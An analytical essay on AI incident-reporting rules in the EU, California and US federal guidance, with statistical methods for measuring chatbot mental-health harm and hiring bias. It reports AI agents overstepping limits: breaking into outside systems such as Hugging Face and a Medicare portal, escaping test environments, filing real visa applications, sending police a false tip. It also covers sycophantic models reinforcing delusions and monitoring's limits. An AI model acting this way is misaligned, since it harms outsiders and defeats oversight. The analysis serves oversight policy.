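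Article 55 does not specify a reporting deadline in days. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025, sets deadlines for companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

| What happened | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
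| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The cybersecurity category is the most important addition. SB 53 requires companies to report stolen weights only after someone has died or been injured, but a company that follows the code reports a serious theft within five days. The code also requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

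According to act legal, the Commission has published a reporting template for these models and made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Drug companies have a similar assurance in the United States. The assurance matters more when a single death triggers a report, because developers will often have to report before they know whether their model was responsible.

### Which duties apply now

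Providers of general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce this duty with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

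The Commission has started to use its powers. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that the AI Office had sent information requests about systemic risk to more than 30 providers by 29 August. In late November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission had since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Article 73 is further from taking effect. When the Commission issued the draft guidance, it expected the article to apply from August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until those rules apply, the deadlines in Article 73 have little practical effect, including the two-day deadline for cases such as a hiring tool that discriminates across three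 countries.

The consultation on the draft Article 73 guidance closed on 7 November 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), but the European Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as the first aim of the reporting duty. That aim will be hard to meet if providers disagree about which incidents to report.

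### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

OpenAI told the AI Office about the July break-in at Hugging Face, which California officials had judged to be below their state's threshold. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in.

Fischer and Presta point out that the break-in arguably caused none of the harms in the act's definition. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. In an October Lawfare analysis, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

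The act's wording shows how both could be true. Damage to a company's servers might count as serious harm to property, and taking personal data could infringe data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches is an easier fit, and OpenAI signed the code. Another developer's agent might break into a small software company, take no personal data and cause damage that the owner repairs in a day. If that developer hasn't signed the code, it could reasonably argue that there was no serious incident, even though the agent's conduct might be just as alarming.

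A developer could also argue that the act doesn't cover an unreleased model, because the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Huxiu's commentary treats this as a structural gap, because agents have been escaping during this kind of testing. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the act. The act's recitals give that view some support by stating that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But recitals only help to interpret a law, and no court has settled the question.

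A second OpenAI incident, involving the software repository RubyGems, shows the practical effect of this uncertainty. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. To penalise OpenAI for not reporting, the Commission would first have to show that the incident was serious, and Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

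### Control incidents in the US guidance

The American guidance avoids many of these problems because its definition of a control incident doesn't depend on harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) comes from the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. In a control incident, an agent takes a significant action that nobody instructed and that undermines the rules or controls its operator uses to keep it within its task or under human oversight. The incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.

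The controls can be "explicit or implicit", so a developer can't dismiss an incident just because nobody had told the agent not to break into another company. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, which leaves developers more room to make that argument.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. Suppose an agent follows hidden instructions on a web page and emails a customer list to a stranger. An adversary directed that action, so the guidance doesn't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. If the agent sends the list on its own initiative to help finish a task, that is a control incident. The distinction is useful to engineers, who would fix the two problems differently, but the customers are equally exposed. A law based on this definition would need a second category for hijacked agents.

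The guidance also distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or information is the target. The Hugging Face break-in was both, but an agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves machinery without permission may cause a control incident without hacking anything.

A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. For example, a firewall might block an agent that tries to leave its test environment. This definition covers events at a much earlier stage than a harm threshold does. The Hugging Face break-in was a full incident under the federal definition, but it looks like a near miss under a law that counts casualties, because it could have hurt people and didn't.

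The agencies haven't described control incidents entirely consistently. In its press release, the NSA (2026) describes them as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that switches off its developer's monitoring and then does nothing else has compromised a control, so the event could meet the definition in the guidance. But it may have had no real-world impact, so a company relying on the press release could decide not to report it.

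### Twenty visa applications and a false police tip

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two events from Anthropic's October 2026 disclosures that a harm threshold would almost certainly miss. In the first, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

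The countable harm was close to zero. Nobody was injured, and the main harm was probably some officials' wasted time. The failure is still worth knowing about, because a model that fails to distinguish a practice form from a real one, or disregards the difference, could do far more damage with access to a payment system. Hoefer thinks the episode looks much like a control incident. One incident is enough to trigger a report, so it doesn't matter whether the 20 applications count as one incident or 20.

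In the second event, a model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. The tip could have led officers to question or arrest an innocent person.

A shorter deadline would have done little to reduce that delay, because most of it came before Anthropic knew what had happened. Anthropic's notice would probably have met even SB 53's deadline of 15 days from discovery. By contrast, according to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. A deadline of a few days would have addressed that delay.

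To shorten the first kind of delay, developers have to look for incidents. The federal guidance recommends monitoring agents for unexpected activity and checking that the monitors work, and it cautions against relying on AI monitors alone. Monitoring is difficult at the scale of current testing. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because the tests produce more data than people can read.

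One advantage of a trigger based on an agent's behaviour is that the developer's logs may contain the evidence, so the developer can search old tests for similar events. It couldn't use its logs to find everyone who was later injured after using a chatbot.

### What companies must do in the United States

The federal guidance lists ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, coordinating with affected parties and sharing information publicly. The agencies offer channels for reporting incidents and near misses, but developers are not required to use them.

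The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, used stronger language in October, saying that a developer whose model is involved in an incident "must immediately disclose" it and promptly repair any damage. At its first formal meeting, later that month, it asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for reporting such events to the federal government. Hoefer notes that the task force is looking at a wider range of events than the guidance covers, including jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its restrictions.

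No statute seems to support the word "must". Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. Companies may still comply, because they have good reasons to stay on good terms with the White House. But without a written definition and a deadline, it is hard to tell whether a company has complied, and a later administration could drop the demand.

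According to Merken and Scarcella, one bill in Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, and its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". The bill would come close to making the control-incident trigger mandatory. Senators are also considering a proposal to let the Commerce Department demand evidence that companies are taking precautions. This might reveal weak controls before an incident, but it isn't a reporting trigger.

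A federal rule already uses a trigger without a number, requiring public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is "material" to investors. Because the test concerns shareholders, a very large company could reasonably decide that a break-in that matters a great deal for AI safety isn't material. The rule also doesn't apply to private companies.

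### Whether near misses should be mandatory

GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, disagree about what to do with less serious events. GovAI would make near-miss reporting mandatory. It observes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, hacked companies and the developers' own disclosures, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It also wants developers to plan a fix for each failure, with someone checking that they carry it out, and to share the lessons across the industry. EU law doesn't require developers to share such lessons routinely.

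The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends narrow mandatory triggers with "concrete thresholds or harm categories", and voluntary channels for near misses and other lesser events. It argues that trivial reports will hide the important ones if the definition is too broad, and that companies will interpret a vague definition differently, so their reports won't be comparable. It also warns that companies will share less with each other if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report.

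The concern about volume has some basis. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. If a developer had to write a full report each time an agent tried to get into a system it was locked out of, the reports could easily run into the thousands. NHTSA can review most crash reports quickly, but an account of what several hundred agents did over a weekend would take much longer to read.

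The voluntary channel is harder to assess. The Forum's members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements, but its paper describes none of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how companies implement and use the agreement. In May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments, so a warning could reach every large developer without reaching a regulator.

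That paper came out two months before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all since disclosed that their models gained access to outside systems. These incidents weaken the case for relying on voluntary sharing, whose results outsiders can't check. They don't prove that it failed, because nobody outside the Forum knows what the companies told each other or whether it prevented other incidents.

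The two sides may mean different things by a lesser event, so they disagree less than they appear to. The Forum lists loss of control among the serious risks that reporting should address. A trigger that applied whenever an agent entered another organisation's systems without permission would be narrow and concrete, and it would cover the break-in without requiring a report of every blocked attempt. The remaining disagreement is about blocked attempts and events inside a company that never affect outsiders.

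On near misses, GovAI has the better argument if reports can be brief and have some legal protection. AI developers have nothing like the protection that European aviation law gives people who report their mistakes. Hoefer points out that a candid report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California sued OpenAI within months of the break-in. Without protection, mandatory reports would probably be cautious and written by lawyers. A protected but voluntary scheme might attract as few companies as the voluntary railway scheme did.

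The Forum also wants deadlines that allow time for thorough analysis. This makes sense for a final report, but the Medicare case shows the drawback of allowing that time for the first notice. The EU accepts an incomplete report and asks for the rest later, which addresses most of the Forum's concern.

### What the adjectives leave to the company

Replacing a number with "serious" or "significant" leaves part of the threshold to the company's judgement. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a commentary written before the act took effect, asked how companies could apply the word "serious" uniformly when it determines whether the reporting process starts. The authority normally sees only the incidents that a company has judged serious, so it may never learn about the borderline cases it would need to see in order to correct the company's judgement.

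But a numeric threshold doesn't remove judgement either. Both SB 53 and the EU definition leave the company to judge causation and, for injuries but not deaths, seriousness. The EU's test of causation is looser. SB 53 also makes the company decide which injuries belong to the same incident.

With control incidents, the developer has to judge its agent's conduct, which it can often do on the day it finds the evidence. But people can still disagree about what counts as "significant". One engineer might call the visa applications significant because the model acted on a live government system, while another might call them trivial because all 20 forms were incomplete and nobody processed them. The guidance tells companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, and leaves common scores for future work. Until those exist, two companies could follow the guidance carefully and classify the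 same event differently.

Regulators can limit this discretion without returning to a casualty count. They could publish worked examples and state that certain events always count, such as an agent gaining access to an outside system, falsifying its logs or disabling a monitor. They could also require companies to record the incidents they decide not to report. The EU's data protection law does this by requiring organisations to document every breach. Article 55 of the AI Act requires documentation only of serious incidents, so a developer that decides an incident wasn't serious may have no duty under that article to record that decision. The AI Office can ask for information, but it would first need to know about the incident.

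A clearer definition of a control incident would still not cover models that harm people while staying within their operator's controls. A model can misread prescriptions, or a chatbot can give a distressed user a harmful answer, without escaping or deceiving anyone. A trigger for those cases has to depend on the harm itself.

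## Chatbots and mental health: counting harm spread over millions of users

Some people who show signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking while talking to a chatbot were ill before they used it. The conversation may help some of them, make others worse and make no difference to the rest. A law that counted only the people a chatbot had made worse would require knowing how each person would have fared without it. Developers don't know this, and the figures they publish don't measure it.

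### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of ChatGPT users who show each of three kinds of warning sign. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people by assuming 800 million weekly users, a figure from OpenAI's chief executive that Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites alongside the estimates.

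| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

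One person can show several of these signs, so adding the rows could count people more than once. The weekly figures can't be converted into a yearly count either. The number of people showing signs of psychosis or mania over a year could be anywhere from 560,000, if they were the same people every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week.

Because the signs are so rare, small detection errors matter a great deal. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, but it doesn't give the error rates. Suppose 400,000 users a week really had such an emergency and the detector found 80% of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else, it would add about 240,000 people, for a total of 560,000. More than four in ten of the people flagged would be false alarms, and the detector would have missed 80,000 real cases.

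OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable. It doesn't appear to have published new percentages by early December 2026.

More recent research measures how models behave rather than how many users are unwell. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and simulated users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of these conversations, depending on the model. The older GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so the percentages don't show how often real conversations go wrong. But the models can be compared fairly because each faced the same simulated users.

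### Why a sign is not a harm

A message about hearing voices is evidence that the user is unwell, but it doesn't show that the chatbot was the cause. Counting the chatbot's bad replies could come closer to measuring harm. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut the rate of replies that broke its guidelines by 65% in difficult mental health conversations, but it didn't publish the starting rate for real conversations. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and the first would leave ten times as many bad replies. Experts also disagree about which replies are bad. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

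A chatbot's bad reply may not have caused the harm that followed. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, but not her therapist, parents or best friend. In the months before her death, she had left her job and was looking for another, slept badly, and became anxious and then depressed. Having somewhere private to talk may have kept her from seeking help, or without it she might have told nobody at all. Her family can read the chatbot's replies, but nobody can tell from them which is true.

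Courts will have to decide whether ChatGPT caused harm in some cases anyway. The family of a 16-year-old who died by suicide has sued OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT encouraged the act, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* reports that a court has coordinated several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California.

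### A 1% increase in 80,000 deaths

Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users, and 10 in every 100,000 of them die by suicide each year, which is close to the worldwide rate. Then 80,000 users will die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone.

If the chatbot raised the rate by 1%, it would cause 800 more deaths, far above a threshold of 50. But an analyst could detect the increase from the total only by knowing the base rate precisely. If the true base rate were 10.1 per 100,000 instead of 10, there would be 80,800 deaths even if the chatbot had no effect. To detect 50 extra deaths this way, the analyst would need to know the base rate to within about 0.06%.

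Nobody knows the base rate of suicide among chatbot users precisely enough to detect 800 extra deaths a year. The annual suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people worldwide and about 14 in the United States, and it varies with age and sex. Among 800 million users, the expected yearly total would be 72,000 if they resembled the world's population and 112,000 if they resembled Americans. Chance variation is much smaller, typically about 280 deaths in a yearly total of 80,000, so 800 extra deaths would stand out if the base rate were certain.

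The base rate also makes individual cases misleading. About 1,500 of these users would die by suicide every week, many of them soon after using the chatbot. If one in twenty had mentioned suicidal thoughts to it, there would be about 4,000 such deaths a year even if the product were harmless. US drug companies must report a new kind of fatal reaction whether or not they think the drug caused it. The same rule for chatbots would produce thousands of reports, and a regulator would have no good way to tell which deaths the chatbot had contributed to.

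A chatbot that harms some people and helps others might not change the total number of deaths. If it contributed to 1,200 deaths and prevented 1,200 others, the total would still be 80,000. A law that counts harms would include the 1,200 deaths without subtracting the deaths prevented, while a study of death rates would find no effect.

### Comparison groups, timing and experiments

Comparing users with non-users avoids assuming a base rate, but it works only if the two groups would otherwise face the same risk. People who are lonely or can't sleep may use a chatbot more, and they are also more likely to become ill. Researchers can adjust for measured differences, such as age or an earlier diagnosis, but probably not for how difficult someone's past month was.

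Data on how much each person uses a chatbot can help show whether it contributes to illness. If illness becomes more common as use increases, the chatbot is a more plausible cause, though distress could also lead people to use it more. OpenAI released its first figures on teenage users in October 2026. Teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). The second figure is more useful for studying harm, because an average can stay low while a small group uses the chatbot for hours at a time.

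OpenAI also reported that teenagers paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where they saw a reminder to take a break, and took this as a sign that its measures work. But some of those teenagers would have stopped anyway, and nobody can tell how many without a similar group who saw no reminder.

Timing can separate cause from effect more convincingly, especially when a model changes suddenly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model encouraged users to stop taking medication and endorsed conspiracy theories, and how OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later after complaints spread online. The change didn't depend on how lonely or ill each user was, so researchers could compare psychiatric emergencies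 before, during and after that week. They would need a fairly common outcome, because small increases in rare ones are hard to distinguish from chance. If 1,500 suicides were expected in a week, the actual number would typically differ by about 40 by chance, and an increase of less than 5% would be hard to detect.

Slower harms don't produce such a clear before and after. Dai and colleagues contrast the April update with Reddit posts about "spiritual delusions" that had developed over weeks of conversations and led to no comparable response from OpenAI. They also cite an analysis that found Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship increased substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. A regulator could have noticed this trend almost as it happened. But the posts can't show how common such use was or what it caused, because outsiders don't have the usage data.

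An experiment is the most reliable way to establish cause. A developer could give a new safeguard to a random half of its users first and compare the two halves. But even a huge experiment may be too small to measure effects on rare outcomes. If a developer split all 800 million users and followed them for a year, each half would have about 40,000 suicides. A 1% difference would be 400 deaths, and chance alone typically produces a difference of about 280.

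An experiment limited to people at high risk could show more with far fewer users. Suppose one million users have a suicide rate of 1,000 per 100,000 a year, and a safeguard lowers it by 10%. If half of them had the safeguard for a year, there would be 4,500 deaths in that group and 5,000 in the other, a difference about five times as large as chance typically produces. But withholding a safeguard from people at risk would be wrong once there was good evidence that it worked. Researchers would also have to link chatbot accounts to death records, and many users would reasonably object.

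### Testing reports as they arrive

Reports from users can show that a harm falls disproportionately on one group, even when nobody knows how many people the product has harmed in total. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) develops a test that an analyst can update after every report. Like the proportional reporting ratio in drug safety, the test uses shares of reports, but it compares each group's share of reports with its share of users.

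The analyst first lists the groups, such as women under 25, and finds each group's share of all users. The next step is to choose a factor, β, for how much over-representation matters. The test flags a group when there is strong evidence that

share of reports > β × share of users

One version of the test works like a series of bets. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. If p is the group's share of users and λ is a stake between 0 and 1, each report multiplies the gambler's money by

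1 + λ(1 − βp) if the report comes from the group, or

1 − λβp if it doesn't.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, β is 2 and the stake is 1. Each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8, and each other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group supplies exactly 20% of reports, the bets are fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching $100 is at most one in 100. With ten groups and a limit of $100 for each, the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group is at most 10%. These bounds hold no matter how often the analyst checks, whereas an ordinary significance test becomes unreliable if repeated after every report. If the group supplies 40% of reports, the gambler will typically reach $100 after about 46 reports. The actual method adjusts the stake as reports arrive.

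The test identifies groups that report more harm, but concluding that they suffer more harm requires an assumption about how readily they report it. Dai and colleagues define b as the largest factor by which a group's ratio of reports to actual harms could exceed the average ratio. If the test flags a group at β, the group's risk is at least β/b times the average. With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, its risk is at least 1.4 times the average. If news stories about teenagers and chatbots made teenagers twice as likely as average to report a given harm, b would be 2, and the test could flag them at β = 2 even if they faced no extra risk.

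The researchers first applied the test to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, processing the reports in the order they had arrived. With β at 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The studies that confirmed young men as the group most at risk came later. This comparison makes the test look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. A regulator watching 1,000 possible reactions would need about twice as many reports of each reaction to keep the same overall risk of a false alarm.

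The second, harder trial used 2019 data on mortgage applications to three large US lenders, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The harm was being refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The researchers simulated the complaints, so they could check each flagged group against the real data. When people with healthier finances were more likely to complain, the betting version with β at 1.2 flagged its first group after an average of 638 complaints. On average, that group's true risk was 1.70 times the average for all applicants. With β at 1.8, the first flag took more than 16,000 complaints.

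A faster version of the test did badly when people with the worst finances complained most. With β at 1.6, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 complaints, but the groups it flagged had a true risk only 1.05 times the average. An analyst who assumed that every group complained equally readily would have greatly overstated the harm.

For a chatbot, the groups could be age bands, levels of use or model versions. If a new version served 10% of users but accounted for 40% of reports of delusions, the test could flag it after a few dozen reports, long before a count reached 500. The developer would have to supply each version's share of users. The test would miss a chatbot that harmed every group at the same rate, because each group's share of reports would match its share of users.

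### A hiring model and the four-fifths rule

An employer that uses a model to screen job applicants has better data than a chatbot developer, because it knows everyone who applied and whom the model rejected. US employment guidelines issued in 1978 include a numeric test for such data, called the four-fifths rule. It divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the result is below 0.8, federal agencies generally regard it as evidence of "adverse impact".

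Suppose a model screens 10,000 men and 10,000 women and passes 1,000 of the men and 700 of the women. The selection rates are 10% and 7%, a ratio of 0.7, so the model fails the test. A rejected woman couldn't detect this from her own case, since the model also rejected 90% of the men.

The ratio doesn't account for the amount of data, and neither did the old doubling test for drug reactions. If a model selects two of 20 men and one of 20 women, the ratio is 0.5, but chance could easily explain the difference. If it selects 10% of 100,000 men and 8.5% of 100,000 women, the ratio is 0.85 and the model passes the test, although it selects 1,500 fewer women and chance could hardly explain the gap. The guidelines therefore allow agencies to consider statistical significance. Failing the test doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, because the employer may be able to show that its selection method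 is related to the job.

A reporting law could adapt the rule by requiring the supplier of a hiring model to calculate the ratio across its customers and report a result below 0.8 that is unlikely to be due to chance. The calculation would also help companies recognise infringements covered by the EU's fundamental-rights trigger. The supplier should compare applicants for similar jobs, since combining very different jobs can create or hide a gap.

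Complaints from applicants would be a poor substitute if the law defined the harm too broadly. In the first example, women make up 9,300 of the 18,300 people rejected, or 51%, so they would barely be over-represented among complainants if everyone who was rejected complained. If 1,200 people of each sex were qualified and the model passed only qualified people, it rejected 200 qualified men and 500 qualified women. Women would then make up 71% of the qualified people it rejected, and Dai and colleagues' test could flag them with β at 1.2.

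### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined how well reporting criteria cope with real cases, including psychological harm from chatbots. They built a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and worked through ten incidents with it. The framework has eight criteria:

1. AI was a cause of the incident.
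2. No existing rule excludes the incident, as some do for military uses.
3. The incident involves help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen model weights or loss of control, which calls for immediate escalation even if nobody has suffered harm.
4. It shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case assessors judge them together.
5. The harm falls into a recognised category and reaches at least level 4 on a five-level severity scale.
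6. Containing it requires several countries to cooperate.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. A near miss has revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

An incident doesn't have to meet all eight. The assessors work through them in order and then escalate the incident, send an alert or discard it.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hacking with Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; disinformation planted in AI training data |
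| Alert | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The Grok case shows that whether harm crosses a threshold depends on the unit used to count it. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made sexualised images of real people, including minors, without their consent. At the peak, they made about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues judged that a single image might score level 2 or 3 and that millions together would reach level 4 or 5. A threshold of 50 images would have been useless, because at that rate users passed it every half minute. SB 53's casualty threshold covers only deaths and serious injuries, so the count under it would probably have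 stayed at zero.

The researchers identified four patterns in existing laws that cause authorities to miss incidents. Some rules require confirmed harm even when the danger is visible earlier, as with stolen model weights. Others apply to each incident separately and miss harm that accumulates. The third pattern concerns thresholds. Some are hard for a company to apply because it can't observe what they describe, such as an infringement of fundamental rights, while SB 53's is precise but excludes moderate harm, such as a data breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 users. The fourth pattern, the most relevant to chatbots, is that laws are written for separate events. Psychological harm from chatbots is a standing condition, a continuing harm across a large population with no clear start, end or single event.

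The scoring of the chatbot and Grok cases is less solid than it appears in the table. The framework requires level 4 for escalation on severity, but Gomez and colleagues report that neither case reached level 4 in any category of harm. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for combining scores. The assessors therefore escalated because they judged the harm to be worse in total than in any one category. The paper also counts suicidal thoughts among the signs in OpenAI's 0.07%, although OpenAI reported those separately. It uses the resulting 500,000 users as evidence of harm, but OpenAI had measured only signs.

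The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different results. They chose the ten incidents to cover different kinds of risk, so escalating five doesn't mean that the framework would catch half of all incidents. They also had no independent list of correct answers. The exercise is better at revealing where criteria are unclear than at measuring how often they work, and the researchers recommend repeating it with people from several kinds of organisation.

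### Reporting a departure from a tolerated rate

If some of a chatbot's users are always in crisis, a trigger that depends on the presence of harm would have the developer reporting either all the time or never. Gomez and colleagues propose instead that developers report when the rate, severity or distribution of harm changes abnormally. They borrow the idea from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a tolerated level and the Bank of England requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption would be intolerable.

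Under the proposal, developers first agree on categories of harm and then monitor them continuously. Limits are set only after that. A sudden spike, a sustained rise, or a rate above a fixed limit could trigger a report.

Suppose a developer normally finds signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users, and the regulator sets the limit at 0.08%. If the rate rises to 0.085% after a model update, the developer must report it, even without proof that the update harmed anyone. Growth alone wouldn't trigger a report, because the limit is a rate. If the limit were instead a fixed count of 600,000 people, a product with a constant rate of 0.07% would reach it at about 860 million weekly users.

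The measured rate can also rise because the detector has changed. In the earlier example, the detector found real cases in 0.04% of users and wrongly flagged another 0.03%. If a new version wrongly flagged 0.045%, the total would rise from 0.07% to 0.085% even if users' health had not changed. The developer could check for this by running both versions on the same week's conversations.

A detector that misses more cases would lower the rate, and outsiders might not notice. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, describes tests on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's account. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but the parents' accounts received no alerts. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked, and that most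 of the tests may have ended before then. The testers said some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations received alerts. Whichever explanation is right, a count of alerts would have missed these conversations.

Human review doesn't fill this gap. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has to search millions of messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

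A more basic difficulty is the lack of a baseline. OpenAI's figures cover only one period, and other developers measure different things. Gomez and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, fewer than one in 1,000 of which showed a severe potential to "disempower" users, for example by distorting their beliefs. That share increased between late 2024 and late 2025, which is the kind of rise a tolerance rule is meant to catch. It can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.07%, because the two companies counted different signs in different units.

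The first baseline may already include a lot of harm. If only a change from the baseline triggers a report, that level of harm would never trigger one, and a developer with a dangerous product would start with a high limit. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting one limit for all similar products, though a chatbot that attracts more people in distress would then look worse even if it treated them well. Repeated tests with simulated users, like Transluce's, would help show whether a chatbot behaves worse or has more vulnerable users.

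### California's yearly count of crisis referrals

California's SB 243 (2025) will create a regular count for part of this problem. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referring the user to a crisis service such as a helpline. As enacted, the law requires them to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many of these referrals they made in the previous calendar year. The reports may not contain personal information about users, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which receives them, must publish the data.

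The duty has no harm threshold, so operators can't avoid reporting by splitting incidents, and they don't have to decide whether their chatbots caused harm. But the number of referrals they report is hard to interpret. Suppose two chatbots each have a million conversations in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts. One detects 90% of them and makes 900,000 referrals, while the other detects 10% and makes 100,000. Someone who read referrals as a measure of harm would think the second chatbot was safer, although it made no referral in 900,000 of those conversations.

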